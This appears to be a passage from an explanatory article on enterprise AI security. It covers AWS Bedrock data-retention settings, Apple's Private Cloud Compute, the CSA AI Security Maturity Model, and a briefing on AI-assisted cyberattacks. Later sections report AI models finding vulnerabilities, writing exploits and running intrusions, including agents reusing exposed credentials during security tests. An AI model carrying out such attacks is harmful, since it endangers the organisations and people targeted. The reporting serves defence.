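AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a "legacy" mode. AWS says accounts that still use it don't have to change anything because Bedrock doesn't share content with model providers "today". Changing the setting is still a good idea, because an account left on the old mode has already given permission if AWS ever resumes sharing. Farris's policy still works because it blocks every mode except `none`. AWS also publishes a looser policy, which blocks only the two modes that permit human review, for companies that can accept retention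 but not review.

From 9 November 2026, *Covered Models* adds Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to the list of models whose prompts and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days by default. On Bedrock, Fable 5.2 requires `aws_review`. Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved partners and isn't listed on AWS's data retention page, so a partner that wants to use it through AWS should ask AWS to confirm in writing who may review the partner's prompts.

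Customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use the Fable models with zero retention, for internal purposes, until 31 December 2026. The companies plan to let these customers keep the retained text in their own AWS accounts after that date, under their own encryption keys, with automated review and no human reviewers. Anthropic's temporary offer doesn't cover the Mythos models.

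For the Fable models, Farris's main complaint no longer applies, and AWS's promise not to share prompts with model providers is accurate again. But AWS now keeps text that it would not have kept with earlier Claude models, and its staff may read some of it. Farris had also complained that AWS didn't say how it would tell customers if a model's retention terms changed, though this change was in customers' favour.

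### A service designed not to read its users' data

Two years before the Bedrock dispute, Mogull wrote about a service that handles access differently. *On TidBITS* (Rich, 2024) summarises his article on Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the aim is that nobody except the user, not even Apple, can access personal data sent there.

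Apple publishes measurements of the software its servers are supposed to run, and the user's device checks a server against them before sending it a request. Mogull explains in *How Apple Intelligence Sets a New Bar for AI Security* that the device also encrypts the request so that any other hardware would lack the keys to read it. A third party relays the traffic so that Apple can't see who sent it, and an attacker who took over one server couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it. According to a reply in the article's online discussion, the device sends only the data a request needs, and the server erases it afterwards.

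Mogull was impressed that Apple had planned for an attacker with physical access to its servers, and that outsiders could keep checking the system. He called it "trust but verify on steroids". Bedrock customers have to take more of AWS's claims on trust. AWS says the service has "zero operator access" but makes an exception for abuse detection, and in June it added a setting that changed who could read some prompts. Apple would have to change its servers' software to do the same, and the measurements it publishes are meant to reveal such a change.

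Apple's design would also prevent the monitoring that Anthropic wants. If a server erases each request and can't link it to a sender, it can't be used to detect one person trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt. Mogull also observed that Apple had more freedom to design its controls because its system served one purpose, whereas Bedrock runs many developers' models for many kinds of customer. However, Apple no longer needs to own the servers. In an announcement that Willison quotes, it describes extending Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud for complex reasoning and for agents that use tools. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would be a compromise between the two approaches, because the text would still be checked for misuse, but automatically, and the customer would hold the keys.

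## A maturity model for company AI security, and the response to AI-assisted attacks

When AWS added a data-sharing setting to Bedrock in June 2026, customers needed someone to notice it and someone with the authority to forbid it in every account and region. An SCP could then enforce that decision. A maturity model describes, in levels, how a company develops the people and routines for this work. The company can use the model to judge where it stands and choose what to build next.

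CSA released its AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM) on 19 May 2026, a week after the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, released a different model with the same name. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026) writes that companies are adopting AI faster than their security teams can adapt, and that chatbots are in use before procurement has finished reviewing them.

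### What the model covers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) describes a company's whole programme for protecting the AI it uses. It doesn't rate individual chatbots or agents, or how well the security team uses AI in its own work. It assumes the company already has an ordinary security programme. It divides the work into twelve categories in three domains.

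| Domain | Purpose | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Capabilities on which the rest depends | Governance; Organisation Management; IAM; Security Monitoring |
| Structural | Protection of each AI deployment | Infrastructure Security and Resilience; Model Security; Application Security; Data Security |
| Procedural | Processes that sustain the protection | Risk and Provider Assessment and Management; AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain Security; Privacy, Compliance and Audit; Incident Response |

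Governance includes deciding who may approve a use of AI. Organisation Management turns those decisions into technical limits, so Farris's SCP for Bedrock would belong there. CSA advises most companies to start with the foundational domain, because without working governance and identity the rest is "mostly aspirational". This order of work applies Mogull's 2024 argument about governance failures.

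Mogull modelled the AISMM on his earlier Cloud Security Maturity Model (CSMM), which Securosis developed with the research firm IANS and CSA. Nine of the twelve categories in IANS's *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025) carry over under nearly the same names. The AISMM combines network security, workload security and resilience, which were separate categories, into one. This makes room for Model Security and for a category on coding assistants and the AI components in a company's software.

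The CSMM also included sample settings for meeting each control objective, complete for AWS but not yet for Microsoft or Google. The AISMM workbook has no sample settings. A companion document instead explains why CSA chose each objective and what evidence would show that a company meets it. Leaving out the settings is reasonable when AI products come from hundreds of suppliers, but customers have to do more to turn objectives into settings.

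Both models take their five levels from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a scale first devised for software development. The levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Mogull's launch post misprints "CMM-aligned" as "CCM-aligned", but CCM stands for CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix. Level 1 has no objectives because a company at that level has no AI-specific capabilities to measure. Each category has one to three objectives at every higher level, so the model has 48 to 144 in total.

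The AISMM also labels each objective with the deployment types it applies to, which the CSMM did not do. A self-hosted model runs on infrastructure the company owns. With platform as a service (PaaS), the company uses a model through a cloud provider's managed service, such as Bedrock. The third type, API/SaaS, covers calling a model developer's service directly and using an AI feature inside someone else's software. A company that only buys software with AI in it can ignore the objectives about running its own inference servers.

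### One category from Level 2 to Level 5

Every objective has an identifier, such as MOD-03.1 for the first Level 3 objective in Model Security. CSA provides the full set in a workbook to people who sign in, and publicly describes one Level 2 indicator, "manual reconciliation across three sources". Consider how an imaginary insurer might progress from there. The first step uses that indicator. The later steps are illustrations based on CSA's descriptions of Model Security and the levels, not objectives from the workbook.

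At Level 1, nobody at the insurer knows which models its staff use. At Level 2, an analyst manually compares the list of approved models with the cloud bill and the finance department's list of software suppliers every quarter, and finds that the claims team is using an unapproved model. A colleague could repeat the check, but because it happens only once a quarter, the claims team may have been sending customers' files to that model for three months before the analyst found out.

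At Level 3, the insurer has one registry and one approval procedure for the whole company. Every application must name an approved model and an exact version, so that an update can't change its behaviour unnoticed. At Level 4, software compares the registry daily with the models that are running and alerts the security team to any difference. At Level 5, the deployment system blocks any application whose model isn't in the registry, and the insurer uses its monitoring results to revise the approval conditions.

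CSA lists logs, configurations, registry entries, dashboards, training records and decision documents as evidence assessors can inspect. For the quarterly comparison, an assessor might ask for the last four results and proof that someone followed up on the differences. For the daily check, the assessor could look at the alert settings and trace a few alerts to see what the team did about them.

CSA marks each objective as manual, automated or either, according to how a company can realistically assess it. A person has to assess most governance objectives, because software can't determine whether a committee considered a risk properly. Scanning tools can check many technical objectives, and Mogull told Sean Martin that he wanted companies to be able to connect them directly to their maturity tracking. FireMon, which had bought Mogull's startup, had already done part of this for the CSMM by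 offering a free service that assessed a company's cloud accounts against that model.

An automated check can confirm that a setting is on without showing that it works. In June, a company whose detector was set to match the wrong event name would still have passed a check that Bedrock logging was on.

The levels are also a poor guide to how much work each control takes. In the insurer's case, blocking an unapproved model outright looks like Level 5 behaviour, but on AWS an SCP can do much of it in a few lines. A company at Level 2 should not wait to write that policy. CSA allows this, because it treats the dependencies between levels in different categories as guidance rather than strict requirements.

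### The programme and the list of controls

The AISMM can show that a company has a good process for approving models, but not that a particular claims chatbot is secure. For that, CSA has the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls for AI deployments. The first version had 243 controls in 18 domains, according to CSA's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247, also in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). An accompanying questionnaire, the AI CAIQ, lets a provider or customer declare which controls it has in place.

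The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls the entries in both documents "control objectives", but they serve different purposes. One AICM entry requires independent audits at least once a year, and a customer either meets that requirement or has something to fix. CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* directs the auditor to confirm that the customer isn't relying only on its provider's audits, and to examine the customer's own procedures for scheduling audits.

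An AISMM objective shows how far the programme has developed, and it may describe a state that nobody should be content with. For example, comparing three lists by hand shows that a company has reached Level 2, but CSA deliberately keeps it out of the AICM because it would be a poor final control. Where the AISMM and the AICM overlap, the workbook gives the AICM reference, so a company aiming for Level 4 in Model Security can look up many of the detailed controls it will need.

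### Why most companies should stop short of Level 5

CSA advises companies not to aim for Level 5 in every category, and says most shouldn't aim for it even in most categories. Moving up from Level 4 is often difficult and expensive, and for many uses of AI it reduces risk too little to justify the cost. For many enterprises, CSA suggests Levels 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural domains, and Level 5 only in a few categories that matter most to them. A smaller company might reasonably start with Levels 2 to 3. The CSMM gave much the same advice.

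The daily check might be enough for the insurer if its staff use five models and add one or two a year. Automatic refusal and constant revision of the approval rules would make more sense at a bank where hundreds of developers deploy agents every week. Different parts of one company can be at different levels, since a team running agents in live systems needs more protection than an office that has just started using a writing assistant.

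The process starts with a self-assessment that CSA expects to take 30 minutes. The company then sets a target and a deadline for each category, compares its work with the objectives, and assigns someone to close each gap. CSA suggests a full reassessment every year, and suggests that larger or riskier companies also check their most urgent gaps every quarter.

The advice is sensible, and publishers of maturity models don't usually tell people not to aim for the top level. But CSA gives no figures for what each level costs or how much risk it removes. A security chief who wants to defend Level 3 to a board can use the model's terms but has to supply those figures.

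### The evidence behind the levels

The model depends on CSA's inference that if a company meets a Level 3 objective, it is probably at or near Level 3 in that category. The companion document gives a one-sentence reason for each such inference, and those reasons are the expert judgement that most needs testing.

CSA put the model's structure through public review but released the objectives without doing so. Sean Martin reports that 60 reviewers made more than 600 comments. Mogull explains that the review covered the categories, the domains and the definitions of the levels, and that it led CSA to add the deployment types. For CSMM 2.0, the public could also review the objectives before they became final. Mogull acknowledged the difference and said companies needed the AI maturity model too urgently to wait.

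CSA doesn't appear to have published a revision since then, or any data showing that companies at higher levels have fewer incidents. Such data would be hard to interpret, because a company with better monitoring will discover attacks that a less mature company misses, so its incident count could rise as its security improves. Richer companies can also afford both higher levels and better staff. A fairer test would follow the same companies over several years and compare how quickly they contained similar attacks.

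CSA lets companies replace an objective with one that suits them better, as long as it represents the same level. This makes the model easier to use, but two companies' Level 3s may not be comparable. Companies may also treat individual objectives as their only targets, which IANS warned CSMM users not to do. For example, an insurer might build a perfect model registry because an assessor will ask for one.

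CSA also has a financial interest in the model. In March 2026 it announced new enterprise memberships centred on an "Operational Maturity Roadmap", and Mogull says the AISMM is the foundation for the AI part of it. Members begin with an assessment, then get monthly guidance from CSA's analysts and an annual progress report, so CSA reports on the results of its own advice, using its own model. The model is free, and Mogull gives a plausible reason for the programme. He had spent years as a consultant helping clients apply CSA's research one at a time, which doesn't scale. But an outside assessor would be better placed to tell a member that its subscription had achieved little.

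Other organisations published competing models in the same months, including OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Accenture with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, published by Cycode, quotes Rock Lambros as "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment". Cycode, which sells security software, considers that reaction healthy but mostly wrong, because it finds the good models useful. The AISMM is easiest to defend as a way to organise work and assign owners; its levels are still untested as a measure of safety.

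### The "Mythos-ready" briefing

The AISMM is about protecting a company's own AI. A month before its release, Mogull co-wrote advice on dealing with attackers who use AI, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (Evron, Mogull and Lee, 2026), which explains how to build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. Gadi Evron, the lead author, runs the security company Knostic and advises CSA, and Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer at SANS.

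The immediate cause of the briefing was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 contributors produced the briefing over one weekend, and over 250 chief information security officers reviewed it. Its central claim is that attackers can now turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack within hours, faster than companies install patches. Patches can also help attackers, because AI can find the vulnerability by comparing the old and new code.

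The average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than one day in 2026, according to a tracker called the Zero Day Clock. The comparison may exaggerate the change. If the tracker groups vulnerabilities by year of disclosure, attackers have had seven years to exploit those from 2019, but had had less than four months to exploit those from 2026 when the briefing appeared. Any slower attacks on the 2026 vulnerabilities would be missing from the average. But an average under a day is far below four months, so the missing attacks probably don't explain the whole fall.

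The other figures measure different things. In internal tests, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for the Firefox browser, while the previous best model succeeded twice under the same conditions. This is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a company that has other defences. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, and defenders could use AI in the same way.

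Two of the examples were actual attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to run entire attacks against about 30 targets. The security company Sysdig documented an AI-based attack that gained administrator access in eight minutes. These cases show that AI-based attacks were happening outside the laboratory by April, but not how common they were.

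The briefing lists eleven priority actions, some for the same week, some for the next 45 days and others for the next year. The first is to use AI agents to find vulnerabilities in the company's own code before an attacker does. Within 12 months, the company should have a permanent vulnerability operations ("VulnOps") team that uses automation to search all its software continuously. The briefing also warns that security staff will burn out if the number of repairs rises but staffing doesn't.

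SANS notes that the first action "skips governance entirely". This seems to conflict with Mogull's view that nearly every cloud breach begins as a governance failure, and with the AISMM's advice to start with governance. The two are compatible if the scan is an emergency measure, since a company can look for faults before it has settled who owns each system. But once the agents report several hundred faults, somebody has to decide which repairs come first and ensure that the teams make them.

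### What attackers were doing by November

For some months after the briefing, defenders saw far more patches but no matching rise in attacks. This was still true in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report by Alexander Martin of the news site The Record. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The briefing's forecast of a growing burden on the people who install patches was holding up well.

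On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally designed for authorised security tests, which has AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. They ran the agents on cheap open models or on illicitly resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the main tool of this kind and says it was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

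The agency confirmed the briefing's point about speed. AI agents searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they used was new, and the tools didn't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It gave the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes.

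This matches the simple causes of breaches that Mogull identified in 2024. In most cases, the models that reached real systems during the summer's security tests also used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The NCSC's finding therefore supports the briefing's urgency more than its first action, because scanning code for unknown faults won't remove an old password from a shared folder. A company with limited staff would do better to remove static credentials and close exposed systems first, then start continuous scanning. That order could change. The NCSC warned in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

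Evron, Mogull and Lee also argue that security teams without AI agents will fall further behind attackers who have them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees that attackers have the advantage for now, but thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. How far they disagree depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Reporting a fault that doesn't exist wastes an engineer's afternoon, but an agent that mistakes a normal payment system for an intruder and shuts it down causes the kind of outage the company was trying to prevent. Pointing agents at code, as the briefing recommends, mostly carries the smaller risk, provided they can't change live systems on their own.
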